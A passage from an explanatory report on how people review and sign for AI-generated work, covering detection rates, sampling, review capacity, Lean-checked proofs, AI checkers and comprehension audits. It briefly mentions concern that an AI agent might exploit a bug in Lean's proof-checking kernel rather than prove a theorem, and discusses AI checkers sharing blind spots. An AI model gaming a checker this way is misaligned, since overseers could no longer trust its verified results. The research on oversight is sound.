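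Time pressure is a more familiar cause. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, or an hour and a half for 20 notes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Volume makes both problems worse. More time does not fully solve them, however. Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case and the radiologists in the explanation study had no time limit, but flawed advice still misled many of them.

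Finally, reviewers may lose the skill that reviewing depends on. The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain some of the drop, and that the study doesn't show whether any loss of skill lasts.

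### Finding errors and understanding the work

Almost all of these experiments count errors found or correct answers. They don't test whether the reviewer could explain the work or say what would change if the facts changed. Two experiments with programmers measured this more directly.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could produce complete, correct code, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

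Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, reported that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was smallest on questions about reading code and largest on debugging, which means finding an error and working out why it happens. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. Debugging is the skill most like reviewing an AI's draft, so the result is worrying for signers who have never done the work themselves.

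Scores depended heavily on how developers used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find or fix their mistakes, averaged 24% and took the longest. The two who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result averaged 86%, well above the group without AI.

Two people are far too few to rely on, and they may simply have been better programmers. But their method is the most like a signer's, and it suggests that someone can come to understand a draft without having written it.

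*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understood their own finished work. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students did not know they would be questioned afterward.

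Students with the agent finished faster and wrote more accurate code than those without it, but did substantially worse on questions about the code. Among students with the agent, beginners submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less. An employer who looked only at the finished games could not have told which students understood their code.

More careful review was associated with better understanding, though the groups were small. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending another prompt. The careful reviewers tended to know more about web programming already. They still scored below the chatbot group's average.

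The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which are the closest to Woodward's what-if questions. Using the agent may have weakened the students' memory of the code more than their ability to reason about it, although the study was too small to settle this.

The students who had understood their code better were more successful when they later had to add features without the agent, even after the researchers accounted for the quality of the original code.

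Neither experiment measured how many planted errors people found in an AI's draft, so the link between understanding and detection is partly an inference. To notice that a draft is wrong, a reviewer needs some idea of what a correct one would look like. A dictionary is enough to catch a misspelt drug name, but catching the error in the case of the child with ketoacidosis requires knowing what the symptoms mean. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study presumably did know, and most of them still missed it. Understanding helps a reviewer find such an error only if they apply it to the draft.

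### What a signature is worth

A detection rate makes it possible to calculate how much a signature should reassure the person who relies on it. Let p be the chance that a draft contains a serious error, d the reviewer's detection rate, and f the share of sound drafts that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The chance that an approved draft still contains an error is then

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

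The top line counts the faulty drafts that get through, and the bottom line counts everything the reviewer approves.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error. A reviewer who catches a third of them, as the doctors did with the patient messages, lets about 67 through. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 sound drafts, 855 of those get through. About 7.2% of the 922 approved drafts are then faulty, compared with 10% without review, so the review has reduced the error rate by less than a third.

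| Review | Chance of an error after approval |
|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10% |
| Catches a third of errors | 7.2% |
| Two such reviewers, working independently | 5.2% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 1.2% |

The last three rows assume that each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound drafts. About six independent reviewers who each catch a third of errors would match one who catches 90%. In practice they would rarely be independent, because the second reviewer usually knows that the first has approved the draft. They may also all miss the same subtle errors.

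Someone who sees only the signature can't tell these reviewers apart. If a client assumes the reviewer caught 90% of the errors but the reviewer caught only a third, the client will expect 10% of the errors to remain when about 67% do.

The value of review also changes as AI improves. If only 1% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer who catches a third of them reduces the risk from 1% to 0.7%. But this reviewer rejects about 15 sound drafts for each error caught. If the reviewer's changes introduce an error into more than about one in 15 of those sound drafts, the review adds more errors than it removes, even if the reviewer perfectly corrects every error they catch.

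That is a realistic danger. In the kidney trial described earlier, doctors often stuck with a wrong diagnosis when the AI had offered the right one. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a *JAMA* article by Emanuel and colleagues, who argue that physicians' supervision may sometimes lower accuracy. They report that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found people too reluctant to accept it, experts most of all. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, and most of their evidence comes from written or simulated cases, but the arithmetic supports their concern.

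A mistaken rejection does much less harm if it only leads to a second look. A reviewer who asks why the draft ignores the pond and accepts a good answer loses a few minutes and introduces no error.

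## Checking output that is too long to read in full

Reviewers can't properly review work that needs more hours than they have, a limit that Naito writes as V × L ≤ C. Most of the detection experiments used material short enough to read in full, but an AI system can produce a 900-page report or thousands of lines of code overnight. The signer then has to decide what to leave unread.

### Why more reviewers only postpone the problem

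Organisations usually add reviewers at a fairly steady rate, but the amount of AI work may grow by a percentage each year, so every increase is larger than the last. Suppose a firm has 1,000 hours of reviewing to do this year and just enough reviewers to do it. The work grows by 30% a year, and the firm's hiring adds 300 hours of reviewing time a year.

| Year | Hours needed | Hours available | Share of the needed time |
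|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,690 | 1,600 | 95% |
| 5 | 3,713 | 2,500 | 67% |
| 10 | 13,786 | 4,000 | 29% |

Hiring keeps up for a year and then falls further and further behind. In Naito's general version, load grows at a compound rate g, and capacity grows each year by a fixed fraction a of its starting level. If capacity starts out s times as large as the load, the load catches up after t years, where

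t = [ln(s) + ln(1 + at)] / ln(1 + g)

Capacity enters this formula only through a logarithm, so large increases add little time. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity once adds ln(2) / ln(1.3), or about 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, because halving it to 15% nearly doubles the time left.

Naito describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the 30% is only an illustration. The result also depends on how quickly reviewers can check each item. If the number of items rises by 30% a year but better tools cut the time for each by 20% a year, the load grows by only 4% a year. Naito doubts that review time will fall like this, because a reviewer still has to work out whether each passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, and then act on whatever passes, but nobody seems to have measured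 whether it does.

There is some evidence that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

An overloaded organisation may also fail to notice the decline, because it mostly knows about the errors its reviewers catch. If reviewers used to find 60 of every 100 errors and now find 30, the firm records half as many errors. A manager could easily mistake this for an improvement in the AI.

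### Thinner review in open-source AI projects

The best data on what happens to review as output grows come from software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. Contributors propose changes, which other people can review and comment on before the project accepts them. The study covered between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes a quarter and compared early 2024, before AI coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026.

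Over that time, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. The table leaves out 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. Its last two rows are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Reviewers' comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
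| Lines in an average reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments on an average reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line have fallen by more than half, while comments per change have fallen by only about a quarter. AI-assisted changes get as many comments as the others. Much of the per-line decline comes from changes getting longer while reviewers make roughly one comment on each. Reviewers may well be spreading the same attention over more code.

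The 42 high-volume accounts, which use automation tools, got much less review. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Among repositories active throughout the study, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so much of the drop probably comes from a change in which projects were in the data.

These figures are only proxies for attention. A reviewer might read 600 lines carefully and have nothing to say, or write one comment after reading ten. The line counts include automatically generated files, which hardly anyone discusses, and the comment counts leave out reviewers' summaries. The gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other changes also disappears when the researchers give more weight to repositories with more core contributors. The proxies still have some value, since earlier research found that projects with more participation in review had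 fewer defects after release. But Bodkin and colleagues warn that neither a stable figure nor a falling one proves how good comprehension is, which is partly why they want auditors to question the people responsible.

### Checking a random sample

A signer who can't check everything can check a random part of it. Suppose an AI system writes a report containing 1,200 factual statements, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the signer checks 300 of them. If p is the chance that a statement is wrong, d the share of errors the signer recognises, and n the number of statements checked, the chance of finding at least one error is

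1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

A signer who recognises every error in the sample has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A signer who recognises a third of them, like the doctors who reviewed drafted messages, has about a 63% chance.

The great advantage of random sampling is that the sample barely has to grow with the report. A signer needs to check about 300 statements for that 95% chance, whether the report has 1,200 statements or 120,000. The signer can also use the sample to fairly estimate the error rate of the whole document, provided he or she knows roughly how many errors the checking misses.

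That proviso matters most when the signer finds no errors in the sample. Finding none in 300 statements is good evidence that fewer than about 1% of the report's statements are wrong, if the signer recognises every error. A signer who recognises only a third of errors could get the same result with an error rate of 3%, or 36 wrong statements in the report.

Sampling is also much better for testing a document than for correcting it. About 12 of the 1,200 statements are wrong, and the sample will contain about three of them. If the signer corrects those three and approves the report, about nine errors remain. The sensible response to an error is usually to check more statements or send the whole report back.

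A signer who checks only a sample is particularly likely to miss a single disastrous mistake in an otherwise accurate document, or a cluster of errors in one section. A sample of a quarter of the statements has a 25% chance of including the single mistake, and a signer who recognises a third of errors has about an 8% chance of catching it. If the report has 40 sections of 30 statements and all 12 errors are in one section, a signer who reads ten whole sections has only a 25% chance of reading the right one. A sample of 300 scattered statements would almost certainly include at least one of those errors, but it makes contradictions within a section harder to notice.

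The same arithmetic applies to whole jobs. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of jobs would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. As AI output improves, reviewers will find fewer failures with the same number of random checks.

### Checking the riskiest parts

Signers can find more errors with fewer checks if they know where errors tend to be. Suppose 200 of the 1,200 statements are doses, totals or quotations from sources, and these contain eight of the 12 errors. A signer who checks all 200 and recognises every error finds eight, while 300 random checks find an average of three.

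This is how experienced people naturally review, and for most documents it is probably the best use of the first few hours. But it misses errors in places nobody thought of as risky. Someone who went straight to the numbers in the drainage draft would have skipped its one mention of the pond. Ideas about risk also go out of date. A firm that learned to check citations because last year's model invented them may now be using a model that gets citations right but makes a different mistake.

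The signer also can't use a targeted sample to estimate how accurate the whole document is. Eight errors in 200 statements is a rate of 4%, four times the rate in the full report. Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random and others for their importance or signs of poor review, and reporting the two groups separately.

In the example, the signer has 100 checks left after finishing the risky statements. If the signer checks a random 100 of the other 1,000 statements, the chance of finding at least one of the four remaining errors is about one in three. That is a weak test of a single report, but a firm that did it on every report would learn within a few months whether it was right about which statements are risky.

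### Work in a form that can be checked

The signer can also ask for work that takes less time to check. An AI system can give the source page for every figure, keep its calculations as live formulas, and label which statements are quotations and which are its own judgments. These requests take almost no effort, and the labels would save the reviewer some of the sorting that Naito describes. They don't help much with judgments such as whether a risk is acceptable, because the reviewer can't check those against a source page.

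In mathematics, a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). A computer generally does the checking because there are too many steps for a person.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and code written for Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no paper. The code is 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it.

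Mathematicians were nevertheless sure within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

- The hypothesis is stated correctly in Lean. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
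- The proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it, working from an exported copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

Computers can do nearly all the work on the last three, but the first needs people who know what the Riemann hypothesis means. Rubinstein (2026) published a separate check, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which sets out the release's five theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis and its generalisation. Someone who wants to vouch for the result has to understand those five statements, but can leave checking the 175,187 files behind them to a computer.

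Skipping that step can be embarrassing. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Fewer than half came with Lean code. For around 38 of 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who heard that a paper "came with Lean code" might easily have assumed it did.

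The checking software can have faults too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that every Lean proof has to pass a small trusted program called the kernel. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Lean's developers now encourage people to run several independent checkers, and two of those used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Trust in the result ultimately rests on something people have examined closely, as the engineer's trust rests on rainfall measurements.

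None of this explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright. A mathematician could therefore sign a statement that the hypothesis is true, with more confidence than almost any journal referee has ever had, and still be unable to explain the proof. That may be enough if other people need only the result.

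Users of most professional work need more than a valid derivation. Software could prove that the drain's figure of 64 cubic feet per second follows from the Rational Method and the inputs, but that wouldn't show that the method suits a site with a pond. The engineer still has to judge whether the software proved the statement that matters.

### A second AI as the checker

Where a formal proof isn't available, a firm can have another language model read the whole document. This costs little, and the model doesn't get tired as a human reader would.

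Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6, which had apparently written the pieces, reviewed them in a new session without the original conversation. Three models from other companies also reviewed them. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%.

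The study doesn't quite show that a firm should always use a different company's model. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer. A cheap model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Stronger models released since then would presumably find more errors, but the better pair in this experiment missed about 65 of the 150.

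A second checker helps most when it misses different errors from the first. Two checkers that each find 70% of errors independently will together miss 9%. If they both miss the same errors, they will together miss 30%, and the second checker will provide reassurance without finding anything new.

Most of the evidence suggests that models share many blind spots:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of tests, according to Song, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.
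- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two went wrong in the same places.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It tested three leading models as checkers of research and coding work, and their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the models' errors are independent. If two checkers each got about 10% of items wrong for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that at least one got wrong. The models may therefore tend to make different errors and still share more of them than chance would produce. A second model is probably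 worth its small cost, but two AI approvals deserve much less weight than two independent ones would.

A checker can also fall behind the model it checks. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) tested the same checker on mathematics answers from increasingly capable models. The checker missed a larger share of the errors as the models improved, because the remaining errors were subtler. A firm that upgrades its drafting tool but keeps the same checker could therefore weaken its review.

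Naito's more basic objection is that an AI checker can be wrong, so somebody has to check it too. A person who approves work because an unexamined checker passed it "certifies what has not been reviewed."

An AI checker is a good way to find errors in a long document, but it gives the signer much less reason to believe that none remain. If the checker reports that the total on page 412 doesn't match the table on page 388, the signer can look at both pages and doesn't need to trust the checker. But if it reports nothing about the other 898 pages, the signer has only the checker's reputation to go on.

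A firm can test the checking model with planted errors, as it might test a human reviewer, which is better than relying on the model's reputation. If the test showed, for example, that the model catches 80% of wrong totals and 30% of missing warnings, the signer could spend their time looking for missing warnings. The firm would need to repeat the test whenever the checking model or the model that produced the output changes.

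### Training models to write answers that others can check

Developers could also train models to produce work that is easier to check. The main method is a game in which a "prover" model writes solutions and a weaker "verifier" model judges whether they are right. Sometimes the prover has to argue for a correct answer, and sometimes it has to convince the verifier that a wrong answer is right. Over several rounds, the verifier gets harder to fool, and the prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier can follow.

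In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues found that training models to give clearer reasoning made them less accurate, a loss they called a "legibility tax". A model trained this way got about 60% of grade-school mathematics problems right, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Few firms would accept that many extra mistakes in exchange for clearer reasoning.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split the job in two. One model, the solver, learns only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that the verifier can check it, while keeping the solver's answer. On a test of 1,024 problems, the results were:

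| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained by a method like the 2024 one | 22.3% |

The tax had almost disappeared. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it kept wrong answers too. A translator that made wrong answers sound convincing would do a signer more harm than good, so the training penalises it when it makes a wrong answer more persuasive than its other attempts at the same problem. If the penalty worked perfectly, a wrong answer would come with an explanation that the verifier could reject.

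The idea is promising but at an early stage. The models were small and several years old, and "checkable" meant checkable by the verifier, which was another model. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check, but they noticed that the rewritten solutions became shorter and better organised.

The method would be harder to apply to professional work because the training needs problems with known answers, which exist for school mathematics but mostly don't for risk assessments or bad-debt estimates. The translator also writes its explanation after the solver has finished, so the explanation may not describe how the solver reached the answer. That is a problem for a signer who has to explain how the work was done, though it may not matter to one who only has to judge whether the answer is right.

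### Limiting the flow, or signing for less

If none of this brings the work within the available hours, the only choice left is to take on less. Some institutions already limit how much they accept. Naito reports that in 2026 arXiv, the site where scientists post papers before publication, limited each person to two submissions a month. The US patent office tried in 2007 to limit how many claims an application could contain as of right, but applicants challenged the rule in court and the office withdrew it in 2009.

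Limiting one measure of output tends to increase another. When the European Patent Office began charging extra for long lists of claims, applicants filed fewer claims. Patent descriptions have been getting longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but hardly for length. An engineering firm that capped AI drafts at 15 a week might likewise find that each draft doubled in length.

Naito therefore proposes capping the hours of review as well. An office might cap its examiners' total review time at 100 hours a week, below the point where its records show error rates starting to rise. Whatever they don't finish waits until the next week. If too much keeps arriving, the queue grows without limit and the office eventually has to turn work away. Managers and clients can at least see a long queue, whereas hurried approvals look the same as careful ones. In Naito's simulations, which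 rely on assumed growth rates, the full scheme, which also makes large submissions more burdensome for the sender, postponed overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review.

The strongest argument against a cap is that delay does harm too. If AI drafts are already more accurate than the work they replace, holding them back for a full human review might leave people worse off. Naito replies that where errors are very harmful, the total number of serious failures matters more than the rate. A thousand reports with a 2% error rate contain 20 faulty ones, while 5,000 reports with a 1% rate contain 50. But the extra 4,000 reports presumably helped someone. A cap makes the most sense where one failure can do great damage and the extra output is only mildly useful.

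A firm has an easier choice than a patent office because it commissions the drafts itself. The Centro directors' argument that they had too many papers to read failed for a similar reason, because the board controlled what it received. The firm can often ask for a shorter document. A signer with time for 300 checks can check every statement in a report that contains 240, though someone then has to consider what the AI left out.

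The signer can also limit the signature to what they have reviewed. An engineer who has reviewed the drainage but not the traffic forecasts can seal only the drainage and say so in writing. This isn't always possible. The law fixes the wording of a chief executive's certificate, for example. It also requires other people to cover the rest. Five specialists could each honestly sign their own part of a 900-page report without anyone having read the whole report. Somebody still has to sign for how the parts fit together, which is where the Hyatt walkway error occurred.

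## Testing whether the signer understood

People judge their own understanding badly, so a firm that wants to know whether its signers understand what they sign needs someone else to test them. A signature under the word "reviewed" is only the signer's own report, and most sign-off procedures require little more. A few industries have tested people in similar positions for decades.

### Why asking the signer is not enough

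In 2002, the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand everyday devices. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked. They claimed less understanding after writing the explanations than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and they have found it in experts as well as novices.

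A signer's understanding of a calculation is mostly of the kind that people overestimate. A signer who thinks they know why the drain needs to carry 64 cubic feet per second may not discover a gap in their understanding until they try to explain it, whereas they would notice at once if they didn't know a fact such as the capital of Hungary.

People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. A finance chief who can run a forecasting tool might therefore honestly report understanding the forecast. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion of understanding will grow as AI makes answers easier to get, because people tend to believe they know whatever they can look up.

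Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 85 people, mostly students, learn a concept with one of four chatbots. Those with an ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at an average of 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher marked their answers at an average of 1.90 out of 3. Those with a chatbot built around self-explanation rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36. With only about 20 people in each group, the difference in scores could be due to chance.

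Self-ratings carry some information. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked programmers to rate their understanding of code they had just produced, and then planted errors in it. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per error found. But 24 of the 33 people who gave ratings chose the top of the scale for their handwritten code, so the ratings could not show which of those 24 understood their code better. These programmers also had nothing to lose by admitting confusion, whereas a signer who admits it may have to delay the work.

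### Five kinds of test

A tester can ask a signer to do at least five things, each of which measures something slightly different:

| Test | What it mainly measures | How someone could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the work without AI help | Whether the signer can connect the result with the reasons for it | Memorise the draft's own explanation |
| Predict what happens if an input changes | Whether the signer knows what the result depends on | Recalculate without asking whether the method still applies |
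| Name the weakest point | Whether the signer knows where the work could fail | Give an answer that fits any document, such as "the data could be wrong" |
| Find planted errors | Whether the signer applies their knowledge when reviewing | Notice only typos and wrong sums |
| Redo a part | Whether the signer can do the work | Follow the steps mechanically |

The first three tests match the three parts of understanding as defined here. Prediction is particularly good at exposing false confidence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of an AI system's behaviour and felt they understood it, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

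Planted errors come closest to measuring what a client cares about, which is whether the signer would have caught a mistake. They are less useful for showing why a signer missed one. A doctor who overlooks a wrong dose may not know the right dose, or may know it but have stopped paying attention, and these problems need different remedies.

The quality of the finished work can't replace any of these tests, as the students' web games showed. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), one programmer who used an AI assistant passed all 13 automated tests of the code but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

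### Questions about one AI-drafted memo

Suppose an AI system has written a memo supporting the manufacturer's estimate that customers will never pay $2 million of the $40 million they owe. It sorts the debts by age and takes the loss rates from the past five years:

| Age of debt | Amount owed | Expected loss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | $30 million | 1% | $0.3 million |
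| Up to 90 days late | $8 million | 10% | $0.8 million |
| More than 90 days late | $2 million | 45% | $0.9 million |

Before the finance chief approves the memo, a colleague could ask the following:

- **Explain.** Why do the oldest debts make up 5% of what customers owe but nearly half of the expected loss?
- **Predict.** The largest customer owes $6 million, none of it due yet, and goes bankrupt tomorrow. What happens to the estimate?
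- **Find the weakest point.** Which assumption would be hardest to defend if the estimate turned out to be wrong?
- **Find the planted error.** Here is a copy of the memo with one mistake in it. What is the mistake?
- **Redo a part.** Estimate the loss on the ten largest debts from those customers' payment records, without looking at the memo's rates.

Asked the second question, a signer who knows only how the table works might move the $6 million from the 1% row to the 10% row and add $540,000 to the estimate. A signer who understands what the rates mean would say that they describe large groups of ordinary customers, so this customer needs a separate estimate, and the loss could exceed the whole $2 million.

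A good answer to the third question might be that the economy grew in all five years, so the rates are probably too low for a slump. The planted error should also take some thought to find. For example, the company might have reissued unpaid invoices with new dates, which would make old debts look as if they were not yet due but leave every sum in the memo correct.

*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) sets out an oral examination for students who use AI to write code. It adds another useful question: "What did the AI decide that you didn't?" Here the AI may have chosen the 90-day boundary. A finance chief who didn't notice that this was a choice could not say how a 60-day boundary would have changed the estimate.

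### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every role in which a person oversees AI requires a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can check an output for more than surface plausibility, rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when the task should stop and go to someone else. Strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another. A tester who follows this rule should not average the three scores, because a doctor who explains diagnoses well but never notices that a case is beyond them is still dangerous.

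Lin and colleagues want people to take the tests without AI help, because they worry about what happens when that help is missing, late or in dispute. They suggest that doctors could review charts containing planted errors, list the possible diagnoses unaided, and decide when to call for help on incomplete evidence. Programmers could diagnose a planted bug or trace the causes of a past failure. Nobody has to do the whole job by hand, and Lin and colleagues say that a programmer need not memorise syntax.

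They also claim that oversight tends to collapse at the threshold instead of declining gradually. This is plausible for emergencies, where somebody either works out what has gone wrong in time or doesn't. But their position paper includes no experiment, and they don't say what score the threshold corresponds to. An organisation would have to choose its own pass mark, much as examiners do now.

Lin and colleagues are more persuasive on how such checks become less effective. If a firm rewards speed, people learn to type the shortest answer that the form accepts, and the firm then has a record of completed checks by people who didn't understand the work. They recommend asking questions specific to the case, and only when the work is new, uncertain or important.

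If the people in a role can't meet the minimum, they see three honest options: change how people and the AI work together, narrow the person's role, or give the responsibility to someone who can take it on. For a sign-off, this would mean finding another signer or limiting what the signature covers.

### The comprehension audit, step by step

The most detailed proposal for an outside test is the comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues designed for companies that build advanced AI. Independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work, assessing the team's understanding rather than the quality of the work. AI now writes much of these companies' own code, and review comments have been declining in the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied.

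The audit works as follows:

1. **Selection.** The auditors spend time inside the company and follow its projects. They pick some work at random and target the rest.
2. **Preparation.** They study the code, experiments and decision records without telling the team. If the records already show good understanding, or the risk is low, they can write a short report and stop there, except for work they chose at random.
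3. **Short notice.** The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which has to happen too soon for anyone to make up for weeks of inattention.
4. **Oral meeting.** For perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to generate answers. They must say if an answer rests on something they learned after they finished the work.
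5. **Grade.** The result is a pass, a conditional pass with gaps to fix by a deadline, or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
6. **Appeal.** A review board can overturn the grade. It relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study.
7. **Consequences.** After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can cost a unit its authority to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases.

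If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold as if it had failed, so a team gains nothing by always being too busy to meet. A failure is not supposed to lead to discipline or hurt anyone's performance review.

The auditors expect different depths of understanding for different subjects:

| Depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed |
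| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside an AI model and why it behaves as it does |

The last row is a sensible concession, since nobody can fully explain a large model's behaviour. A similar tier would suit an engineer who relies on a rainfall table, or a doctor who can't tell from the software which variables mattered.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built software that tests versions of an AI model and automatically promotes the best. The team leader explains the design well and says the software excludes tests that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed tests. A version could therefore win on an unfinished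 test, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails. The error comes to light only because the auditor asks a follow-up question, which a fixed questionnaire might not include.

The other team passes, even though its reasoning is partly wrong. An engineer can't explain an odd test result, but knows it is unexplained, can list the likely causes, and recorded the decision to move on. The auditors recommend more rigour. Flawed work can pass, which would surprise some clients, because checking the work is a separate job.

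### How many audits it takes

If a share f of a company's work would fail an audit, and the auditors choose work at random, the number of audits they need for a chance P of finding at least one failure is

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
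| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The table's figures are correct only if audits catch every team that lacks understanding. If auditors recognise only half of those teams, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and a 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 35 audits instead of 17. Finding one failure is also weak evidence of how common failures are, though it would justify looking harder.

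Nobody has yet piloted the audits, so their accuracy is unknown. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a first trial of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from the company's staff. One aim is for two auditors grading separately to agree at least 90% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues concede that finding no gaps would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the staff understood everything or that the audit didn't work.

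### What the four professions could borrow

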